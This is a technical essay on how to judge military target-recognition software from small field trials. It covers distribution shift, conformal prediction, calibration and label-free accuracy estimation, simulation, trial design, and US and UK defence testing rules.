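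Someone has to choose the size of the permitted shift, and a small trial gives little help. Logs from actual use, unlike the trial alone, could refute a claim that Γ is 3 by showing that steep angles are nine times as common as in the trial. Unlabelled images from a new site could also reveal a large change in appearance. But Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that finite samples can't give accurate estimates of a distance closely related to total variation unless one restricts the possible distributions. Unlabelled images also can't show that the correct label has changed if the images look the same.

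### Lists of names with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction makes the recogniser give a list of types instead of one, and guarantees how often the list includes the true type. Testers first keep some passes at known vehicles out of the network's training. For each of these passes, they score how badly the true type fits, for example as 1 minus the share that softmax gave it. With 30 independent passes and a target of 90%, they use the 28th smallest score as the limit. For a new image, the recogniser lists every type whose score is within the limit.

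If the new pass comes from the same conditions, its score for the true type is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 28 is 28/31, or just over 90%. This guarantee holds whether the network is good or bad, but a bad one produces longer lists. If only vehicles count as independent, one pass at each of ten vehicles is enough for a 90% guarantee. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 vehicles, because with fewer the list would have to include every type.

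Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting the scores with the importance weights. The new image counts too, and its share of the total weight is

w(new) / [Σw(trial) + w(new)].

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" describes a way to produce sets of labels, or ranges of values, that contain the true answer at a chosen rate in new conditions. The method weights each trial example by how likely it is in the new conditions relative to the trial. The guarantee holds if the weights are correct, the rule linking images to labels has not changed, and every new condition had some chance of appearing in the trial. The paper tests the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When the mix of measurements was changed, ordinary conformal intervals, which weight all examples equally, contained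 the true value 82.2% of the time. Intervals with the correct weights reached 90.8%, and those with estimated weights 91.0%.

In the invented trial, a new steep pass has a weight of 9 and the 30 trial passes have a total weight of 30, so the new pass makes up 9/39, or 23%, of the combined weight. The trial scores make up the other 77%, less than the 90% required, so no finite limit is high enough and the recogniser has to list all five types. With at least nine steep passes in the trial, it could have given shorter lists.

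A list of all five types satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the user. Lawal and colleagues counted such an answer as an abstention and measured how often it occurred. They tested 12 methods for stating uncertainty on seven sets of engineering data, with a coverage target of 95%. In familiar conditions, the four conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every data set. When test conditions were mostly or entirely outside the training conditions, average coverage for the 11 methods that always answer fell to between 40% and 75%.

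The weighted conformal method abstained on 85% of those test points, and on 98% in the five data sets with no overlap between training and test conditions. Lawal and colleagues consider abstaining the right response when there is no overlap, because no method based on the old data can guarantee coverage there. For concrete older than any in the training data, the method still answered 3% of the time, but only 67% of those answers covered the true strength.

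Small effective samples also caused the method to abstain when the conditions overlapped. It abstained on at most 1% of points when the effective sample size was above 120, on 54% when it was 12 and on 76% when it was 7. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones did not reduce abstention. In these experiments the method predicted numbers instead of vehicle types, but the weighting works the same way, and a field trial with an effective sample size of 3.7 passes is well below the smallest of these samples.

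The guarantee holds only on average across the whole mix of inputs met in use. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, a method could extend it to every input only with intervals of infinite expected length. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a vehicle type missing from the recogniser's list.

Later versions still need either overlap or new labels. *KMM-CP* (2026) also requires the test conditions to lie within the support of the earlier data. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows the labelling rule to change, but it combines the old data with labelled examples from the new conditions.

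The weights calculated for a small trial can reveal that its conditions overlap poorly with the new ones. To show that the labelling rule has changed, testers need labelled passes from the new conditions, and many of them if the change is slight. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only when a certificate supports the answer. When the share of inputs that fit no known category rose to 30%, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the inputs. Reweighting made no correction when the correct answers changed but the inputs did not. Monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

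## Can confidence scores, unlabelled images or simulation replace trials?

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to the press report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the recogniser first worked with slanted views of one surface-to-surface missile, then with another sensor's views of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time on the second set of data, though its own estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

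The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the failure. The only source is Simpson's public remarks, and the press accounts of them don't give the number of images, the rule for scoring an answer or the accuracy under the original conditions. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* refers to surface-to-air missiles and a "90% confidence interval", but Simpson was apparently talking about the confidence score that a recogniser attaches to its answers. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty of a measured rate.

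A recogniser's average confidence score can greatly overstate its accuracy at a new site. In Simpson's example, the estimate would have been about 65 percentage points too high. If the scores were trustworthy, a buyer could estimate accuracy by averaging them over unlabelled images from the site, without paying to set out vehicles.

### Measuring calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, a recogniser for five equally common types that always answers "tank" with 20% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell the types apart.

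The most widely used measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) defines in the usual way. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the share of right answers in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

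where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose that in the invented trial the recogniser was right in 19 of 20 passes with an average confidence of 95%, and in 8 of 10 with an average confidence of 85%. The gaps are 0 and 5 points, and the ECE is 10/30 × 5, or 1.7 points.

A small trial measures calibration poorly. If a perfectly calibrated recogniser outputs a confidence close to 90% in all 30 passes, the measured ECE averages about 4 points with a single bin, by chance alone. With ten narrow bins of three passes each, it averages about 15 points. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. A recogniser that assigns 90% confidence to every image, and is right about all the tanks and 80% of an equal number of trucks, has an ECE of zero. Testers can calculate the error separately for each type, but that divides the data further.

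Developers often correct poor calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before softmax turns them into shares. In the earlier example where softmax gave "tank" a share of 83%, a T of 2 would lower that share to 53%. The ranking of the types stays the same, so the recogniser's answers don't change. But developers choose T with labelled images from known conditions, and another site may need a different value.

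### Calibration in new conditions

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks calibrated on familiar data are often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared average confidence with true accuracy after temperature scaling. The two differed by 6 percentage points on average for a network trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on other collections with the same labels, and by 13 points for satellite images from other years and regions.

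The error in average confidence was much larger, at 22 to 30 points, on four collections where the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of familiar classes. A comparable case would be a network that learned "tank" from T-72s and was then tested on other tanks.

Newer results show the same pattern. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE of 1.5% for a network tested on the two sets of digit images it had learned from, and 16.2% on a third set. That network was small, but *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy, reports that calibration error also rose greatly for networks trained on ImageNet when the photographs were replaced with paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects.

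### Setting a threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that doesn't require calibrated scores. Testers first measure the recogniser's error rate on labelled images it was not trained on. They then set a threshold so that the share of these images with confidence scores below it equals the error rate. Finally, they run the recogniser on unlabelled images from the new conditions and take the share that scores above the threshold as the predicted accuracy.

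In the invented trial, the recogniser got 3 of 30 passes wrong, an error rate of 10%, so the threshold lies between the third and fourth lowest of the 30 scores. The three lowest scores need not belong to the passes it got wrong. If 140 of 200 unlabelled passes at a new site score above the threshold, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Because only three trial scores fall below the threshold, this prediction would be rough even if the method were sound.

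Garg and colleagues tried the highest softmax share and negative entropy as scores. Negative entropy also reflects how the remaining shares are spread over the other types. With negative entropy and temperature scaling, the predictions were off by 0.8 to 4.9 points on average for variants of standard photograph collections, digits, cell images and satellite images. On the satellite images the error was 2.7 points, compared with 13 for average confidence. But the error rose to between 7 and 18 points when the classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object.

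Those figures are averages over benchmarks, so a tester can't use them as a margin of error for a new site. ATC's prediction, like that of any method without new labels, depends on an assumption about how the new conditions differ. ATC would probably not have caught the failure that Simpson described. If the threshold was 80% and nearly every overhead image received a confidence near 90%, ATC would have predicted an accuracy close to 100%.

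Garg and colleagues also analyse a simplified classifier that uses one genuine cue and one shortcut. They prove that ATC predicts the classifier's accuracy correctly when the shortcut becomes more or less reliable but the genuine cue keeps the same range of strengths. If the clearest examples of the genuine cue disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy. Haze and long range could remove the clearest examples of a genuine cue such as a vehicle's outline.

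### Accuracy on the line and agreement on the line

Another approach uses many networks instead of one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained networks and simpler classifiers on the same data and tested each of them on both familiar and new images. They transformed the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The results then often fell close to a straight line:

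Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in familiar conditions) + b.

The line explained 99.6% of the variance for a re-collected version of ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Once testers know a and b, they can predict another recogniser's score under the new conditions from its score under familiar ones alone. For example, if recognisers that score 90% and 95% at the old site score 60% and 70% at the new one, the line gives about 80% for a recogniser that scores 98% at the old site.

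Finding the line requires labelled images from the new site, so the method can remove the need for repeated trials of later recognisers there, but not for the first trial. There may also be no line. In a test on tissue images from a new hospital, networks that were all 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Agreement on the line, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates accuracy on new images without labelling them. Testers take pairs of networks and measure how often both give the same answer, first on familiar images and then on new ones. When accuracy follows a line, the rate of agreement often follows nearly the same line, so testers can estimate a and b from agreement and apply them to accuracy. In the example above, if one pair agreed on 90% of familiar images and 60% of new ones, and another pair on 95%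 and 70%, the prediction would again be 80%.

Agreement between networks is misleading when they share a mistake. Suppose several networks have all learned to identify vehicles by the patch of ground beneath them. If the crew then moves every vehicle to a patch that belonged to another type, the networks will still agree on every image, but all their answers will be wrong.

### Wider tests of these methods

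Yu and colleagues tested ten label-free methods with 1,444 trained networks on 29 collections. They calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true performance, which is 1 if a method puts the networks in the right order and negative if it tends to reverse the order. They called a method effective if its correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows the results most relevant to target recognition, along with those for one set of artificially degraded photographs for comparison.

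| Change between training and test | ATC | Agreement on the line | Effective methods, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur, noise and similar damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Unusual viewpoints (ObjectNet) | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
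| Wildlife at new camera sites (TerraInc) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Birds on a misleading background (Waterbirds) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |

The results for new viewpoints are fairly encouraging, but all ten methods failed on new camera sites in both wildlife collections. The Waterbirds networks were trained on pictures that usually showed water birds over water, then tested on water birds on land, much like a tank parked on the trucks' patch of grass. ATC did poorly on this test, even though its proof covers a shortcut that becomes less reliable. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks are overconfident about such groups.

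A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the predicted scores are accurate. A method can rank 90 networks perfectly and still predict 85% for one that scores 55%. Its ranking helps a buyer choose among recognisers, but a claim about a single recogniser requires an accurate predicted score.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of method. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on artificially altered heart images, restricted to the two rarest classes. Average confidence was off by 15.1 points. ATC was off by 3.2 points when it used the highest softmax share as its score, but by 18.8 when it used energy, another common score. Without labels from the new conditions, testers would have had no direct way to tell which version of ATC was more accurate.

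None of the 29 collections in *ODP-Bench* contains radar or thermal images of military vehicles. A rough check using the ATRNet-STAR scores doesn't support accuracy on the line, since the rankings on the random split were partly reversed at new azimuths and in new scenes.

### Training on simulated images

Simulated images come already labelled, because the software sets each vehicle's type and position. Researchers mostly train classifiers on simulated images and then test them on measured ones. These experiments show how much the differences between simulated and measured images affect recognition.

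The SAMPLE radar collection is the usual test of simulated training data. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, trained more than thirty kinds of network on its 806 simulated images and tested them on 539 measured ones, repeating each training 100 times because results vary by chance. Accuracy depended heavily on how he prepared the images. Radar brightness spans four or five powers of ten, and networks did poorly when he only rescaled it, because a few very bright pixels dominated. They usually did best when he kept only the 400 brightest pixels and reduced those to six brightness levels. The gap between simulated and measured images therefore depends partly on processing, so a single accuracy figure can't measure a simulator's quality.

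SAMPLE also makes the task easy, partly because its simulated vehicles closely match the real ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAMPLE's azimuths run only from 10 to 80 degrees and leave out the views from straight ahead and from the side, which may be the hardest. Other researchers had reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured images after training only on simulated ones, but accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable set-up.

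Camus and colleagues tried a more realistic test. They downloaded one three-dimensional model for each of the ten MSTAR types from the internet and did not adjust it to the vehicles in the test. Two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, then produced radar images at every half degree of azimuth. MOCEM finds simple reflecting shapes in the model, such as plates and corners, and calculates their echoes with formulas. Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. During training, the researchers randomly varied the resolution, noise, ground clutter and vehicle position.

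Networks trained on simulated images from MOCEM reached 80.6% accuracy on measured MSTAR images, those trained on images from Salsa reached 86.4%, and those trained on both reached 87.9%. The two simulators used the same vehicle models and similar physics, yet the choice between them changed accuracy by almost 6 points. The networks misclassified 20% of T-72s as T-62s, a similar tank.

Shaya's ConvNeXt, trained on measured images, scored 99.1% on the standard MSTAR test, apparently about 11 points better than the 87.9% scored by a network trained on simulated ground and downloaded vehicle models. The lower score may well be better evidence that a network recognises vehicle types, because only Shaya's network could also learn the ground around each vehicle and the features of the particular vehicles in the test. But the 87.9% covers only 14 vehicles at a depression angle of 15 degrees. Camus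 and colleagues report similar results on other measured data the training team had never seen, with different targets and a different radar, but they give no figures.

Some researchers use a neural network to make simulated images look more like measured ones. The network needs measured images to train on, and Camus and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that one such method could not improve images of target types missing from its training data. That method therefore doesn't help with a vehicle that nobody has been able to record.

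### Testing on simulated images

Simulation can replace a trial only if a recogniser's score on simulated images predicts its score on real ones. *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* (d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues, 2019) reports an infrared experiment that gives some evidence on this, although its main purpose was to compare networks.

The researchers built three simulated training sets. The simplest showed flat, uniform hot spots on the vehicles, the next included the flow of heat across each surface, and the third adjusted the heat patterns to match real infrared images and temperature measurements. They tested the trained networks on 40,000 real images of six vehicle types. Every network did better after training on the most realistic set, and the researchers' own network improved its identification score by 14.7%. The paper gives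 only relative gains on the real images, so readers can't calculate how far accuracy fell between simulated and real images.

All the networks scored very similarly on centred vehicles in held-back simulated images, so a buyer who had seen only those scores would have had little reason to prefer one to another. On the real images, the researchers' network identified vehicles 19.5% better than the baseline, an earlier network, while another, much larger network did 6.3% worse than the baseline. The simulated test images came from the same software as the training images, so testing on them could not show which network had learned the software's peculiarities.

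The researchers nevertheless had a good reason to use simulated images to test what happens when the detector places its box slightly off the vehicle, because the hand-drawn boxes on the real images were not precise enough. The network's identification score stayed above 80% when the box was off by up to 30% of its size. This result is useful for comparing designs, but it does not establish that the same limits hold for real images.

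### Correcting simulated passes with real ones

Testers can combine evidence from simulation with evidence from real trials. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that defence programmes should combine results from models and tests of differing realism. Prediction-powered inference does this for an average such as accuracy. It uses many simulated passes to estimate accuracy in simulation, and a few real passes to estimate the simulation's error.

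Testers draw up a list of conditions and select n of them at random for real passes. They also simulate each of those n passes, and then simulate N further passes from the list. Write Y for the result of a real pass and S for the result of a simulated one, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ),

where the first sum covers the N passes that exist only in simulation, and the second covers the n pairs. If the simulation is too optimistic, the second term is negative on average and cancels the error.

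Suppose each of the 30 passes in the invented trial is also simulated. The recogniser is right in 27 real passes and 28 simulated ones, and the results differ on only one pass, which it got right in simulation and wrong in reality. In 3,000 further simulated passes, it is right 96% of the time. Subtracting the 1/30 gap between simulated and real accuracy gives a corrected estimate of 96% − 1/30, or 92.7%.

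The uncertainty depends on how much the differences Y − S vary. Here their variance is about 0.032, compared with 0.09 for the real results alone. The standard formula therefore gives a 95% margin of error of 6.5 points instead of 10.7, the same as about 80 real passes alone would give.

That margin is too optimistic, because it is based on a single disagreement. The exact 95% interval for one event in 30 extends to 17%. If the recogniser is right in simulation but wrong in reality in 17% of passes, its real accuracy could be as low as about 79%. This is still above the 73% lower limit from the real passes alone, but the gain is much smaller than the standard formula suggests.

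*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) explains that the method is an instance of control variates, an older technique for reducing random error in simulations. The general version multiplies the simulated results by a weight, and with the best weight the variance of the estimate is

[var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulated passes, the real passes count as n/(1 − ρ²) passes. A correlation of 0.5 makes 30 passes worth only 40, while 0.8, roughly the value in the example, makes them worth 83. When the simulation is a poor guide to individual passes, running it more often barely helps.

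Published results can be much better than this. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates to self-driving cars at junctions and measured how close each car came to other objects. With 138 paired drives, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The correlation between simulated and real measurements was 0.995, but distance is a continuous quantity, whereas a recogniser's answer is either right or wrong. The simulator had also reconstructed each scene from the log of the real drive, and a simulated radar image made from a downloaded vehicle model is unlikely to match a real one so closely.

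### Conditions without real passes

The random selection is essential. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which both use the method to evaluate robots, choose the real trials at random from the same set of environments that they simulate. To see why, write the error of the simulation in a condition c as

B(c) = real accuracy in c − simulated accuracy in c.

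The paired passes estimate the average of B over the conditions in which they took place. The correction is right for the whole list only if B has the same average over the rest of the list.

Suppose half the list consists of steep angles, but the testers ran all 30 real passes at shallow ones. The simulation gives 96% at both, and the correction of −3.3 points lowers the overall estimate to 92.7%. If real accuracy is 92.7% at shallow angles but 25% at steep ones, as in Simpson's example, the true overall figure is 59%. The stated margin of 6.5 points doesn't allow for this error, and a million more simulated passes wouldn't correct it.

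A few real passes at steep angles would help only a little. Even if the simulation matched the real result in all three of three such passes, the rate of disagreement at steep angles could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Testers who want a separate correction for every angle, site and season need enough real passes in each, unless they can justify assuming that the simulation has the same error in all of them.

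The correction also covers only the vehicles that took part. If the simulator has one model of each type, thousands of simulated passes show how results vary with angle and noise, but not how they vary between one T-72 and another. The only evidence on that comes from the trial's ten vehicles. If testers cannot borrow a vehicle of some type, they have no real passes to pair with the simulated ones, so they cannot correct the simulated score for that type.

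## How should a small trial be designed, and what do defence rules require?

Confidence scores, unlabelled images and simulation all need some real passes to check them. Four depression angles, twelve azimuth sectors, four ranges, five scenes, three weather conditions and ten vehicle types make 28,800 combinations. Flying one pass for each, at 30 passes a day, would take more than two and a half years. Testers can therefore fly only a small share of the combinations, and which ones they choose determines what they can infer about the rest.

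### Covering every pair of conditions

One approach, combinatorial coverage, comes from software testing. A trial has pairwise coverage if every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of every other condition. The 12 azimuth values and 10 vehicle types form 120 pairs, and each pass covers only one of them, so pairwise coverage takes at least 120 passes. It takes no more than that, because testers can arrange the other four conditions so that all the remaining pairs occur within the same 120 passes. Covering every combination of values from any three conditions takes at least 600 passes, and from any four at least 2,400.

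The six conditions have 567 pairs of values, and 30 passes can cover at most 365 (64%) of them. If testers use coarser categories, with four azimuth sectors instead of twelve and five vehicle types instead of ten, 25 passes cover every pair. But each sector is then 90 degrees wide, so very different views of a vehicle count as the same condition.

Pairwise coverage suits software because a faulty program usually fails every time the settings that trigger the fault occur together. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported in 2004 that most of the software failures they examined involved only one or two settings, and none involved more than six. A recogniser is less predictable, and can succeed on one pass and fail on the next under the same settings. If it names trucks correctly half the time from one side, a single pass has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five passes have about a 3% chance.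 Pairwise coverage prevents obvious gaps in a trial, but it doesn't measure the success rate for any pair of settings.

### Factorial, optimal and space-filling designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen values. For example, a trial might compare two depression angles (15° and 45°), two sites, and dry and wet ground. That makes eight combinations, so 32 passes allow four of each. Every pass counts towards all three comparisons, so each comparison has 16 passes at each value. If testers instead start from one standard combination and change one condition at a time, the same 32 passes form four groups of eight. Each comparison then has only eight passes at each value, and the trial can't reveal interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another.

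A fractional factorial design uses a balanced part of the combinations, such as four of these eight:

| Angle | Site | Ground | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | A | dry | 90% |
| 45° | A | wet | 90% |
| 15° | B | wet | 90% |
| 45° | B | dry | 50% |

In this example, accuracy falls only when a steep angle coincides with site B, and it makes no difference whether the ground is wet or dry. But the dry passes average 70% accuracy and the wet ones 90%, so the testers would conclude that dry ground lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. More passes at the same four combinations would make them more confident in this wrong conclusion.

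An optimal design assumes an equation relating the result to the test conditions, then chooses the passes that estimate that equation most precisely. If accuracy changed in a straight line with angle between 15° and 60°, with the same scatter everywhere, the best plan would put half the passes at each end. The variance of the estimated slope would be 44% lower than with equal numbers at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. But without passes in the middle, testers could not detect a curve. When each pass is scored as right or wrong, the best angles also depend on the unknown accuracy. Under the usual logistic equation with one condition, a common criterion puts half the passes where the recogniser is right 82% of the time and half where it is right 18%, but testers have to guess where those points lie.

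A space-filling design spreads the passes evenly over the full span of each condition. In a Latin hypercube of 30 passes, testers divide range, depression angle and azimuth into 30 slices each and use every slice once. This works for measured quantities if accuracy changes smoothly, but not for categories such as factory and wood, which have no values in between. Because each point gets only one pass, testers need a model to estimate the success rate at any point.

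| Design | How testers choose the passes | What they assume about interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | Every combination of the chosen values | Nothing, for the values tested |
| Fractional factorial | A balanced part of the combinations | Those that could mimic a single condition's effect are negligible |
| Optimal | The most precise set for a chosen equation | Only those in the equation exist |
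| Space-filling | Evenly across the range of each condition | Any may exist if accuracy changes smoothly |
| Pairwise coverage | Every pair of values at least once | Failures need at most two conditions and appear whenever those meet |

Testers can't control the weather, and moving to another site may take days, so passes usually come in blocks from one site and one morning. For claims about sites or weather, the number of blocks matters more than the number of passes. Within a site, testers should randomize the order of passes, so that the tanks don't all come before noon, and have vehicles swap parking places. They can then use a background-only control to check whether vehicle type can still be predicted from the ground alone.

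### A logistic model of 30 passes

Thirty passes are too few to estimate accuracy separately in many conditions, but a statistical model can pool them. Suppose a second trial uses the same ten vehicles as the invented trial. The sensor makes one pass at each vehicle at 15°, 30° and 45°, with half the passes at each angle from 2 km and half from 4 km. The recogniser is right in 9 of the ten passes at 15°, 9 at 30° and 6 at 45°. By range, it is right in 14 of the 15 passes at 2 km and 10 of the 15 at 4 km.

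Let p be the chance of a right answer, x = (angle − 30°)/15° and y = range in km − 3. Fitting a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, treating the passes as independent, gives

log[p/(1 − p)] = 1.94 − 1.21x − 1.09y.

Each additional 15° multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.30, and each additional kilometre by about 0.34. At 3 km, the squared standard error of the left-hand side is

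0.467 − 0.452x + 0.530x².

The last term dominates far from the middle of the data. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting back to probabilities, gives these approximate intervals for a range of 3 km:

| Depression angle | In the trial? | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | yes | 96% | 69% to 99.6% |
| 30° | yes | 87% | 65% to 96% |
| 45° | yes | 68% | 33% to 90% |
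| 60° | no | 38% | 5% to 89% |

Pooling narrows the intervals at the tested angles. Taken alone, the ten passes at 30°, with nine right answers, would give an exact interval from 55% to 99.7%. At 60°, the model's interval includes nearly every possible accuracy.

Even the wide interval at 60° is too narrow, because it allows for chance in the 30 results but not for a mistake in the equation. In the equation, every 15° step changes the log-odds by the same amount, at every range. Adding a term in x² lets the effect of each step grow with the angle, and the estimate at 60° then drops from 38% to 2%, outside the original interval. The trial gives little reason to prefer either version, because the straight-line model predicts 9.4, 8.3 and 6.4 correct answers at the three angles, close to the actual 9, 9 and 6.

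With a hundred times as many passes in the same proportions, the straight-line interval at 60° would narrow to 33–45%. The testers could then see that the line fits badly at the tested angles and switch to the curve. But 60° lies outside the range of angles tested, so they could not tell from the data whether the curve holds there.

The intervals also do not account for correlation between the three passes at each vehicle. Accounting for it would widen the interval at 30° but not the one at 60°, because the estimate at 60° depends mainly on how accuracy changes between angles, and the trial measured that change on the same ten vehicles.

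### Where to spend the next passes

Suppose the testers can fly ten more passes. If they fly them at 30° and 3 km, the interval at 60° barely changes. If they fly them at 60° and 3 km, and the classifier gets about four right, as the model predicts, the interval narrows to roughly 17% to 66%. More importantly, the testers would find out if the model was badly wrong there.

An adaptive trial applies this repeatedly, assigning the next passes to the condition where the current estimate is least certain. Testers should also consider how common each condition is in use, since a precise result for a rare one may be of little value. Because the model can report low uncertainty where it is wrong, they should keep some passes for randomly chosen conditions. The plain average over all passes is a poor measure of overall performance after such a trial because difficult conditions are overrepresented.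 Testers should instead report results for each condition or an average weighted by expected use.

The same budget has to pay for vehicles. If adding one costs as much as k passes, and results from two passes at the same vehicle have correlation r, the most economical number of passes per vehicle is about

√[k(1 − r)/r].

With k = 3 and r = 0.25, the best number is three passes per vehicle. A budget of 60 units then buys ten vehicles with three passes each, worth 20 independent observations by the design-effect formula. The same budget could buy 15 vehicles with one pass each, worth 15 observations, or six vehicles with seven passes each, worth about 17. If a vehicle costs as much as 12 passes, the best number rises to six passes per vehicle. Extra frames add almost no independent observations, although they cost almost nothing.

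Testers also need to decide which data to withhold from the developers. Withholding a whole site tests the recogniser on new ground, but if all the vehicles there are also new, testers can't tell whether the site or the vehicles caused a drop in accuracy. A small factorial design separates the two effects by testing both familiar and new vehicles at a familiar site and at a new one. For a claim about angles, testers can withhold every image from one angle. They should report each held-out result separately, because an average over a good site and a bad one doesn't show how accurate the recogniser was at either.

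To let readers judge how far the results carry, a trial report should state:

- the software version, its thresholds and the list of names it could give, with the date on which the developers fixed them;
- the number of vehicles of each type, sites, days, passes and frames, and the counts of right and wrong answers for each condition;
- which vehicles, sites and days also appear in the training or tuning data;
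- how the testers chose the conditions, and which combinations they left out;
- the rules for scoring and excluding images, and the area searched for false alarms;
- the confidence intervals, and whether they treat the frame, pass, vehicle or site as the independent unit;
- the vehicles, places and conditions that the reliability claim covers.

### What the Pentagon's documents ask for

US defence policy distinguishes developmental tests, which help engineers build a system, from operational tests, in which independent testers check whether it works when used as troops would use it. The main document on operational tests of AI is the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as most target recognisers do. It does not cover generative AI or reinforcement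 learning.

Under the manual, developers and testers share one test set, and the testers withhold a second from the developers. This independent set must have no instance in common with the training data, the tuning data or the shared test set. Programme managers must also give testers access to the training data, which lets the testers look for overlap.

The word "instance" is the weak point, because two neighbouring video frames count as different instances. A random split by frame could therefore satisfy the wording while leaving near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Test plans must also describe how the origins of the data differ, which gives a careful tester grounds to ask for new vehicles or a new site. The rule would be stronger if it named the unit to hold out, such as the vehicle or the site.

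The independent set must also represent the conditions of use and include both familiar kinds of example and new ones from outside the training distribution. It may consist of real data, synthetic data or both. Any simulation that supplements live data must pass separate validation and accreditation. Testers must then define the whole space of operating conditions and give a rationale for the system's performance across it. For untested conditions, that rationale can only be an assumption, and the manual would be clearer if it required testers to label it as one.

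The Department of Defense sets no minimum number of vehicles, sites or passes, and no confidence level. The manual calls for "robust statistical analysis" and envisages an independent data set that grows to cover the operational space "with statistical significance". That phrase gives testers little guidance, because statistical significance applies to comparisons rather than collections of images. Test organisations must define their own criteria for an adequate test. One suggested measure is how much the test data differ from the training data. Another is whether the data lack combinations of features that occur in the operational environment, which is close to combinatorial coverage.

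One reasonable argument against a fixed minimum trial size is that the manual ties the scope of testing to risk, and a recogniser that sorts archived images needs less evidence than one that helps choose targets. A programme could still set its own accuracy target and confidence level and use them to calculate how many passes it needs. If it doesn't, a trial of three vehicles and a trial of thirty can both meet the manual's general wording.

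The manual also does not require a full new trial after every update. Programme managers set the criteria for further testing once a system is in the field. Test plans must state when and how often the developers retrain the models, and which tests follow. Testers must also make it possible to detect data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) in good time.

Rerunning an updated recogniser on stored images is an easy first check, but a small archive can miss a serious loss. If the new version keeps all 27 right answers from the invented trial, it could still get wrong up to about 10.5% of the passes that the old version would get right, at 95% confidence. Developers can also tune the software to an archive that is used repeatedly, so testers have to add fresh passes from time to time.

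The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding guidance on tests during development. It acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs can be unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in the input, and they depend in complex ways on the training data. These properties, together with frequent changes to the system, make it hard to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, help write requirements that a feasible test programme can check, and supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Proof can help with well-defined parts of a system, but nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in a thermal image.

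Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, but they don't specify sample sizes.

### What remains in force after the cuts

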